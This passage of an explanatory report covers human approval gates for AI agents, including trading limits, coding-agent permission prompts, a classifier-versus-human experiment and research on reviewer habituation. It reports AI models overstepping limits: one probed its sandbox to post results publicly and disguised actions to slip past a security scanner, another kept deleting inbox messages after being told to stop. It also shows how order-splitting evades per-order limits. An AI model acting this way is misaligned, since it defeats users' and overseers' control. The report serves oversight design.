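| A purchase is above $50,000 or outside an agreed list of shares | Refuses it | Nothing |
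| A purchase is above $20,000, or is the agent's first in that share | Holds it for up to 10 minutes, then drops it | Approves or refuses it |
| A sale reduces an existing holding | Allows it, unless the price is far below the last trade | Reviews it later |
| The account has lost $40,000 since the morning | Cancels open purchases and blocks new ones | Decides what to do with the shares |
| The agent has halted | Keeps it halted | Finds the cause and approves a restart |

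The agent also cannot send money out of the account. Most of the protection comes from limits that work without human input. The person decides whether to approve unusual purchases that might be sensible, and whether to restart the agent after a halt. In both cases, the agent waits until the person answers.

If 2% of the 400 orders need approval, the reviewer gets eight requests a day. At five minutes each, they take 40 minutes, about a tenth of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. One employee can fit that around other work. Five minutes is enough to check the price with a second source, look for news about the company and see how many of its shares the account already holds. The agent's explanation may be useful, but it shouldn't be the only evidence.

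At $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5. If a mistaken purchase loses $1,000 on average and the reviewer catches half of them, the reviews pay for themselves when more than one referred order in 100 is a mistake. This calculation leaves out the good trades that the reviewer refuses. The firm can estimate the rate of mistakes by recording refusals and checking later which were right.

### The same design in a volatile hour

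On an ordinary day the agent sends about 62 orders an hour. Suppose the market starts to fall and the agent sends 200 in one hour. It also makes larger purchases and trades some shares for the first time, so 10% of its orders now need approval. The reviewer gets 20 requests in that hour, and at five minutes each they take 100 minutes to review.

If requests never expired, the reviewer would finish 12 within the hour and have eight left. The average request would wait 24 minutes for an answer, and the last would wait 43 minutes. By then the price would have changed, and the reviewer might be approving a purchase that no longer made sense.

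The ten-minute expiry prevents this, but at least seven purchases lapse without a decision. The firm can probably accept those missed opportunities in a falling market. The software should also stop the agent from resending lapsed orders, or the queue will keep growing. A second reviewer could handle the load but would have little to do on most days. It would be cheaper to block all new purchases automatically whenever three requests are waiting.

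A busy reviewer may instead speed up, and three minutes per request would clear the queue. The firm would have to test whether reviewers make good decisions in that time.

Delaying sales does more harm. Suppose shares are falling by 0.1% of their starting value each minute, or 6% over the hour, and the agent wants to sell a $100,000 holding. If sales also needed approval, a five-minute review would cost $500 and the average wait of 24 minutes would cost $2,400. Adding sales to the queue would make that wait longer. The design therefore lets the agent reduce its holdings without asking, as Coinbase's limits do. However, an agent that believes a false news story can then sell good shares cheaply. The price check limits that loss but doesn't remove it.

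If the agent keeps its $600,000 of shares, they lose $600 a minute, or $36,000 over the hour. If the fall continues at the same rate, the account reaches its $40,000 loss limit about seven minutes later, and the halt takes effect. The agent can't buy any more, but the firm still owns $560,000 of falling shares. The firm loses another $6,000 for every ten minutes that pass before someone decides what to do with them.

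A halt needs a separate rule for open positions. The software shouldn't cancel stop-loss orders, which sell shares if the price falls to a set level, because they limit the loss. The firm could decide in advance that the software will sell half the shares if nobody responds within 15 minutes. Doing nothing may be acceptable for shares bought with the firm's own money, since they may recover, but it is more dangerous for positions bought with borrowed money because the firm can lose more than it put in.

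The restart can wait until someone knows why the account lost money. If the whole market fell and the agent followed its instructions, the firm may only need to decide whether it still wants that strategy. The reviewer should compare the broker's record of trades with the original instructions to rule out a fault in the agent, since a faulty agent may give a convincing but wrong description of what it did.

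### Many small orders

An agent can get around a limit on single orders by sending smaller ones. In the example, it could buy $100,000 of one company's shares in 20 orders of $5,000, without asking for approval once the first purchase of those shares had gone through. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to avoid the check, because trading software routinely splits large orders so that they don't move the price, and an agent may learn that small orders go through faster.

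The usual answer is to limit the total as well. For example, the firm could require approval once the agent has bought more than $50,000 of a share in a day, however many orders it used. Coinbase's 24-hour cap also limits the total, but if a customer sets only a per-order cap of $1,000, the agent could still spend $100,000 over 100 orders.

Someone has to add up the exposure across related shares and across agents. An agent that buys $40,000 of each of five oil companies has made a $200,000 bet on oil without passing a limit on any one share, and five agents with separate limits could do the same between them. Any definition of "related" will always miss some combinations. A limit on the account's total holdings, or on the cash available to the agents, is cruder but much harder to get around.

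### Agents that sell or halt together

A safeguard that works for one account may cause trouble if thousands of accounts use it. Breeden warned that agents could make prices swing more in a crisis if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. Many retail agents may run on the same few AI models, read the same news and have similar instructions. If 1,000 accounts like the one above each tried to sell half of its $600,000 of shares after a 15-minute wait, about $300 million of shares would go up for sale at nearly the same time.

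Halting without selling avoids that wave of orders but takes buyers out of the market, because agents that would normally buy after a fall can't do so until their owners restart them. Firms could vary their loss limits and waiting times so that fewer agents act at once, but each firm sees only its own agents and can't tell whether its limits match those of other firms.

The Bank of England is running simulated markets with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an AI trading agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said the work could also explore guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She did not propose a rule or a threshold. Simulations can show that herding is possible and which designs make it worse, but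 they can't establish how real customers will instruct their agents or when they will switch the agents off.

To halt only AI agents across a market, an exchange would need a way to recognise their orders. The FSB draft suggested that firms give each agent its own identifier to monitor it. If brokers passed these identifiers to exchanges, an exchange could block purchases or sales by agents while other traders continued. That would keep some buyers in the market, but it would also give people a reason to disguise an agent's orders as their own. Without identifiers, an exchange would have to halt everyone, as existing circuit breakers do.

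## Designing approval prompts for other AI agents

A broker can cap a trading agent's mistakes in dollars. Agents that edit files, run commands or use websites have no such common measure, because one command may list a folder's contents and the next may erase them. Designers therefore sort these agents' actions by type and send only some of them to a person for approval.

### Forbid, allow or ask

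In the usual design, software first refuses anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. The forbidden list comes first so that a broad permission can't override it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions for this kind of screening by reversibility (whether anyone can undo them) and impact (how much damage a wrong one would do). Users get more prompts than they will read if the rules class too many harmless actions as risky, and nobody reviews a dangerous action that the rules class as safe.

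Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files, has a simple version of these rules. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI*, the developer labels every type of action in advance:

| Developer's label | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user to approve |
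| Possibly irreversible | Clicking a button | Asks a language model whether the user needs to approve |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Lets the action go ahead |

The middle label is the difficult one, because a click can open a menu or pay for a flight. If the language model misclassifies a payment as a harmless click, the user never gets a prompt. Users can also list the websites the agent may visit, and it needs approval to go anywhere else. Before it starts a task, the agent shows the user a plan, which the user can edit and must accept.

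These labels cover reversibility but not impact, which also mattered to participants when Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try the system. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they considered low-risk, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third option besides approving and refusing, because they often wanted the agent to do something slightly different.

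Commercial products have similar tiers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a plain confirmation mode and a second mode that lets the user change an action's details before it runs. The second mode is close to what Magentic-UI's users wanted.

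Designers can also reduce the number of prompts by making more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins. An agent can move old files to a recycle bin without asking, and the user only has to approve emptying it.

As with trading agents, these rules need enforcement from outside the agent, but *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that some of a coding agent's checkpoints exist only because an instruction requires them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

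### How often people refuse

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, so many users had evidently decided the prompts weren't worth reading.

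*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Approving a setup script, for example, authorises whatever code the script contains, even if the request looks routine. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often skipping the prompts leads to damage.

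### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Actions that only read information skip this check, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can reverse. The classifier checks all other actions in two stages. The first is fast and errs towards blocking, and the second is slower and re-examines whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

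In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of this classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

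The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. In the hypothetical example of an agent that makes 1,000 requests, the prompts were worthwhile if the user caught more than about 11% of the harmful ones. These testers would have been above that threshold early in a session but below it by the end.

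Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Running a command only if the person and the classifier both approved would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, and a person would still have had to answer every prompt. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, so they mostly overlooked the same commands as the classifier. A second check adds little when it fails in the same cases as the first, as with missile-warning sensors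 that share a computer.

This is strong evidence that people working through a stream of prompts miss most dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that the classifier is good enough. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a real developer would. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

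Clearly dangerous commands may also be easier for a classifier to catch than the ones that cause trouble in practice. The earlier test included 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

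Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

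Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from August 14, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business's customers rely on. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% catch rate, because an engineer who reviews one change, knowing it is important, is in a very different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt.

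### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and it describes in ordinary language what the agent would do. Requests to run commands come during the work, and users may need to know a lot about the system to see what a command would change.

The gap shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangers in them. Users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another way to do the job. Magentic-UI's users often edited plans to suit their preferences, and one called this the best part of the interface for safety. To test whether plan review prevents harm, a researcher would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

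An agent may also depart from a plan after a person approves it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. A designer who replaces most command prompts with plan approval still needs enforced limits for the steps that depart from the plan.

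### Letting users write the rules

Letting users decide in advance is another way to cut the number of prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software, all of whom supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

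One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had referred to them, which included all seven unwanted ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve each action and 54% in the group with the AI model. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved each action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the AI model group did not.

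The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. This group saw about 11 prompts, compared with about 18 for the people who approved everything, so showing fewer prompts did not by itself make people more careful. Setting the rules may have made them feel safer than they were, but the experiment can't confirm this.

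The simulation was small and had no real stakes. Late in recruitment, Yan also assigned new participants only to the group that wrote rules, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Even so, a designer who offers an "ask" option should expect most people to choose it. Defaults that forbid the worst actions would protect users who never make a firm choice.

### Showing what an action would complete

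A careful reader may approve a dangerous request when the danger lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse. Misleading content can deceive a reviewer as well as an agent.

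To find out what a prompt should contain, Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers evenly among four designs. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Prompt | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Detailed | The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
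| Full log | The details, the user's original instruction and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence summary | The same facts as the log, organised around the effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, reviewers read a consequence summary showing that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. They judged for themselves whether the user had allowed that, and could follow a link to the recorded steps to check. Software that tracked the agent's actions produced the record, so it didn't depend on the agent's own description.

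The rate of unsafe approvals was 31 percentage points lower with the consequence summary than with the conventional prompt. Most of that reduction came from giving reviewers more information, because the full log alone lowered the rate by 22.5 points. The summary contained nothing that the log lacked, so the remaining 8 points appear to come from better organisation. After adjustment, the estimated effect of organisation was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may have been no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the summary.

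Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. But the volunteers had nothing to do except review requests for about 20 minutes, and half the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand while trying to finish other work has much less reason to look closely.

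The better prompts, which summarize consequences, also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 a day would take a user almost two hours, twice as long as conventional prompts. Users would also refuse a few more harmless requests. The summaries therefore suit the few actions that remain after software has sorted out the obvious ones.

Software that tracks an agent's steps well enough to write these summaries can also block some actions by itself. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small AI models, each in 120 runs designed to end in an unsafe action. The automatic block reduced the number of runs in which the unsafe action was carried out from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, from 104 to 100 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other.

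These results depend on having a complete record of what the agent did. When the software received only part of the record, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and the models completed only 77% of harmless tasks because the software blocked whatever it couldn't assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person and stating what is missing from the record. This is sensible because a person may know why the agent needed a file even when the record doesn't show where the file came from.

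### Choosing when to ask

On a long task, an agent can make a mistake early and build on it for half an hour. If the user checks every step, the agent saves them little work, but if they check only at the end, the agent may have to start again. Zhou, Roy and colleagues built a model that chooses when the user should check during the task (*When Should Users Check?*, 2026).

They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything after it. The model adds up the time this takes. For each possible position of the next checkpoint, the expected time to finish the task is:

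**T = C + gV + Σ eₘ(Sₘ + Rₘ + Vₘ)**

C is the time the user spends on the check, and g is the probability that the agent has made no error since the last check. V is the expected time to finish from the checkpoint if there has been no error. The sum covers each step m at which the first error could have happened, and eₘ is the probability that it happened there. In that case the user spends Sₘ finding and correcting the error, the agent spends Rₘ redoing the work up to the checkpoint, and Vₘ is the expected time to finish from the last correct step. The software works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checkpoints that minimize T. It schedules fewer checks for more reliable agents and more checks when steps take longer to redo.

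Suppose an agent edits images in 12 steps of 10 seconds each and gets each step right 91% of the time. It completes the task without an error in about 32% of runs. If it goes wrong at step 2 and the user looks only at the end, the agent must redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes three steps in 30 seconds. But if the error comes at step 12, the earlier check takes up the user's time without saving any rework.

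The experiment with 48 people followed this pattern. Each person supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

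Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule only with a check at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that the schedule beats a simpler rule, such as a check every four steps. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which kept people alert. The researchers also assumed in their model that anyone who checks will recognise a wrong result. The eight participants in the first study were looking for errors, yet they missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If users caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, most of the checkpoints would take up time without correcting anything.

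The model measures losses only in time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. Neither assumption fits an email sent to the wrong person or a deleted database. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Their schedule is therefore best used to save time on work the agent can repeat, with separate rules for irreversible actions.

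### When software stops the agent

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason and tells it to find a safer way. Claude usually finds one without the user being interrupted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a screen and there is nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

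The two limits catch different problems. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to collect 20 blocks by chance, and three unrelated false alarms in a row would almost never happen. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same harmless task, and a person who knows the task can often tell which.

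Counting blocked actions won't catch an agent whose individual steps all look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside sites, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another occasion, a security scanner blocked the model, and it disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner.

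OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

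OpenAI did not publish a detection rate or say how many of the pauses were false alarms. It described the first version as deliberately conservative and said it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. False alarms matter because the user now decides whether to restart after a pause, as the controllers of the Enbridge pipeline did. If nearly every pause is a false alarm, users will learn to click "continue" as readily as they approve commands.

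In Anthropic's experiment, the testers had refused only 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If auto mode had sent all 937 to the same testers in the same plain prompts, and they had answered as before, 800 would have run. A warning that the classifier had flagged the command would probably have made them more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

The prompt after a stop should look different from an ordinary one. It should state which restriction the agent seems to have broken, quote the user's original instruction and show the steps that led to the alarm. The approval should cover only the blocked action, since a user who accepts one risky command hasn't agreed to the next. For the worst actions, the software shouldn't offer approval at all. Auto mode, for example, doesn't offer it for sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so anyone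 who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

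## Keeping confirmers attentive and testing the gate

An approval prompt is useful only if the person reading it can still spot a dangerous request after weeks of harmless ones. Experiments have found several reasons why people miss dangerous requests, and the remedies differ. A gate's owner has to test it on the people who answer it to find out which reason applies.

### Prompts people have seen before

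Habituation, the decline in attention to a familiar prompt, begins almost at once. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Much of that drop is harmless because people don't need 15 seconds to reread a familiar message, but it becomes a problem when the text changes and they don't notice.

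Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed the decline for longer. They combined brain scans and eye tracking with field experiments in which people received permission warnings over three weeks. By the end, people heeded the warnings much less. Among other participants, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, adherence fell far more slowly and was still high after three weeks.

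Habituation also spreads from one prompt to another. In online experiments, people who had dismissed many ordinary notifications paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen, and the effect depended on how similar the two looked. A prompt for an emergency or an irreversible action therefore needs a distinct layout and way of answering, such as typing an amount instead of clicking "OK".

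Changing a warning's appearance makes people look at it again but adds no information about what is wrong. It would have done little to help the Citigroup trader who overrode a list of 711 warnings, most of which were off the screen.

### Dangers that hardly ever appear

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a rough imitation of airport baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), misses rose from 7% when half the images contained a target to 30% when only 1% did. People missed more targets because they had become used to answering "no", not because the targets were harder to see.

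Many later experiments have replicated the result. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets in some studies where at most a tenth of the images contained one. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners.

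Researchers disagree more about the cause. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe's group then used harder images and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The study measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

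The first explanation suggests a simple safeguard for a gate. The software can hold each approved action for a few seconds and offer an "undo" button, so that people can take back a click they immediately regret. The hold suits ordinary actions but not emergency ones.

Wolfe's group also tried seven remedies, among them forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also produced more false alarms, so part of the gain probably came from people becoming more willing to say "yes". Since forcing people to slow down did not help, greying out the approve button for five seconds may not make users spend that time reading.

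### Trusting a machine that usually works

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of research on overreliance on automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that it affects experts and beginners, both individually and in teams, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It appears mainly when people are doing other work at the same time.

The best-known experiment behind that conclusion is from 1993. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The participants also had to catch faults that the automation missed. They caught about 33% of those faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly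 all of the faults the automation missed.

Some researchers object to calling this complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued that a person with several tasks should check a reliable machine only rarely, so even a sensible strategy will produce some misses. On that view, an experimenter has to show that people checked less often than they should have, and a low catch rate isn't enough. The dispute matters less to the owner of a gate, who loses the same amount either way, but it does affect the remedy. If busy people are already dividing their time well, telling them to be more vigilant won't help, though taking other work away from them might.

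### Pilots who consented without noticing

A confirmer can read a proposal attentively and still not understand what the machine will do. Air traffic controllers can send instructions to an aircraft's computers as data, which the pilot accepts or rejects. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, described two kinds of error that the pilot should catch. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, for example an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out a correct instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect.

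In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict. The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when time was short. They did worst on implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. The abstract gives no detection rates.

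Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look only at the instruments that would confirm what they expect, so they can easily miss extra actions. For example, when a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. A pilot who checks only the runway will miss the deletion. Similarly, a user who asks an AI agent to fix a bug may not notice that it also deletes a test file. A confirmation prompt should therefore list everything the action will change, including what the user didn't ask for.

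People can miss an error even when it is displayed to them. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar numbers.

Distrusting the automation does not prevent missed problems either. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports doctoral research in which pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. Olson attributed the misses to poor feedback and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do. If he is right, warning pilots to "be careful with the automation" would have helped little.

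### Do more confirmers help?

As with missile-warning sensors, a second confirmer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of harmful requests, both will miss 9% of them when their errors are independent and 30% when they overlook the same requests. Most real cases fall between these two figures.

One way to model partly shared errors is to assume that a fifth of harmful requests look fine to every confirmer, because the screen doesn't show the problem or they all share a wrong belief, and that each confirmer independently misses one in eight of the rest. A single confirmer then still misses 30% of harmful requests.

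| Confirmers | Independent misses | A fifth look fine to everyone | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |

In the middle column, adding a second person lowers the rate by almost nine percentage points, and adding a third lowers it by only one more. Adding confirmers can never bring the rate below 20%, but a better screen could.

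Extra confirmers also refuse more harmless requests. If each wrongly refuses 3% and any of them can block the action, two together refuse about 6% and three about 9%. The effect is worse for emergency actions. The hypothetical confirmer in the market halt example approved 80% of true alarms in time and 40% of false ones. If two such people judge independently and both must approve, the system acts on only 64% of true alarms. If either can approve, it acts on 96% of true alarms, but also on 64% of false ones. A designer who adds a second person to an emergency gate should usually let either one approve.

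### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them the entire outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money, three years before the loan was due. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes how this happened in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

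The easiest way to make the payment in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the loan as if Revlon were paying it off in full. Flexcube would then send the principal out of the bank unless staff overrode the default and directed the money to an internal "wash account."

Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye". An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered the payment. His manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. Keeping the principal in the bank required entries in three fields. The Wipro employee filled in only one, and the other two also believed that one was enough. Flexcube warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. Everyone expected the interest to leave, so the warning looked normal.

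All three people therefore checked the screen against the same wrong understanding of the software, and a fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for its money back. Lenders who were owed about $500 million refused, and a trial judge let them keep the money. The appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022.

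Financial Advisor's *Citi Loses Bid to Recoup Massive Mistake in Surprise Ruling* quotes the trial judge's view that the "unprecedented nature of the mistake" suggests that the process had generally worked. This is weak evidence, because the second and third reviewers may have caught many errors, or the first employees may rarely have made any. We could only know which from a count of errors caught and missed.

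A better second check would use different information from the first. Retyping the intended amount would have caught the Citigroup trader's error, and it would have worked here too if the approver had taken the figure from Revlon's instructions without seeing the first employee's entry. The mismatch between $7.8 million and more than $900 million would have stopped the payment. Hiding the first person's decision from the second also helps, because people have less reason to check carefully when they know a colleague has already approved something.

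### Inserting test cases

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners during ordinary work. Software known as threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images have been altered. Whether the screener catches or misses the threat, the software then reveals that it was artificial. The airport gets a catch rate for each screener, and screeners see threats far more often than they would if only real ones appeared.

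The method tests only how well people read an image. Undercover tests, in which someone tries to carry a weapon through a checkpoint, cover the whole process. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screening. A gate needs both kinds of test. A planted request shows whether a person recognises danger on the screen, while a full drill also shows whether the request arrives, whether anyone is there and whether a refusal stops the action.

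*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft published with the non-profit MLCommons, proposes similar tests for people who approve the actions of AI agents at financial firms. A firm would periodically insert proposals with important errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and block the proposals before they take effect. It would also record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and check a sample of the reviews for quality.

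Under the draft, a firm can claim that a person approves every important action only if its logs show real review. If reviewers approve by reflex, the firm must describe the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when unsure, whatever the software's settings. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried this on real deployments. They acknowledge that nobody has established which thresholds to use or whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

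A firm could test its own gate as follows. It first collects requests that it knows to be harmful, ideally from real incidents and near misses, and disguises them as ordinary work. It includes some that are wrong in subtle ways, because a high catch rate on obvious dangers says little about the rest. It then installs a block after the approval step and confirms that the block works before anyone sees a test. Finally, it inserts the cases at random times and records three things:

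| Measure | How to get it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted harmful requests that people refuse | A fall late in a shift or after many prompts |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of harmless requests that people refuse, judged afterwards by someone else | A rise once people know about the tests |
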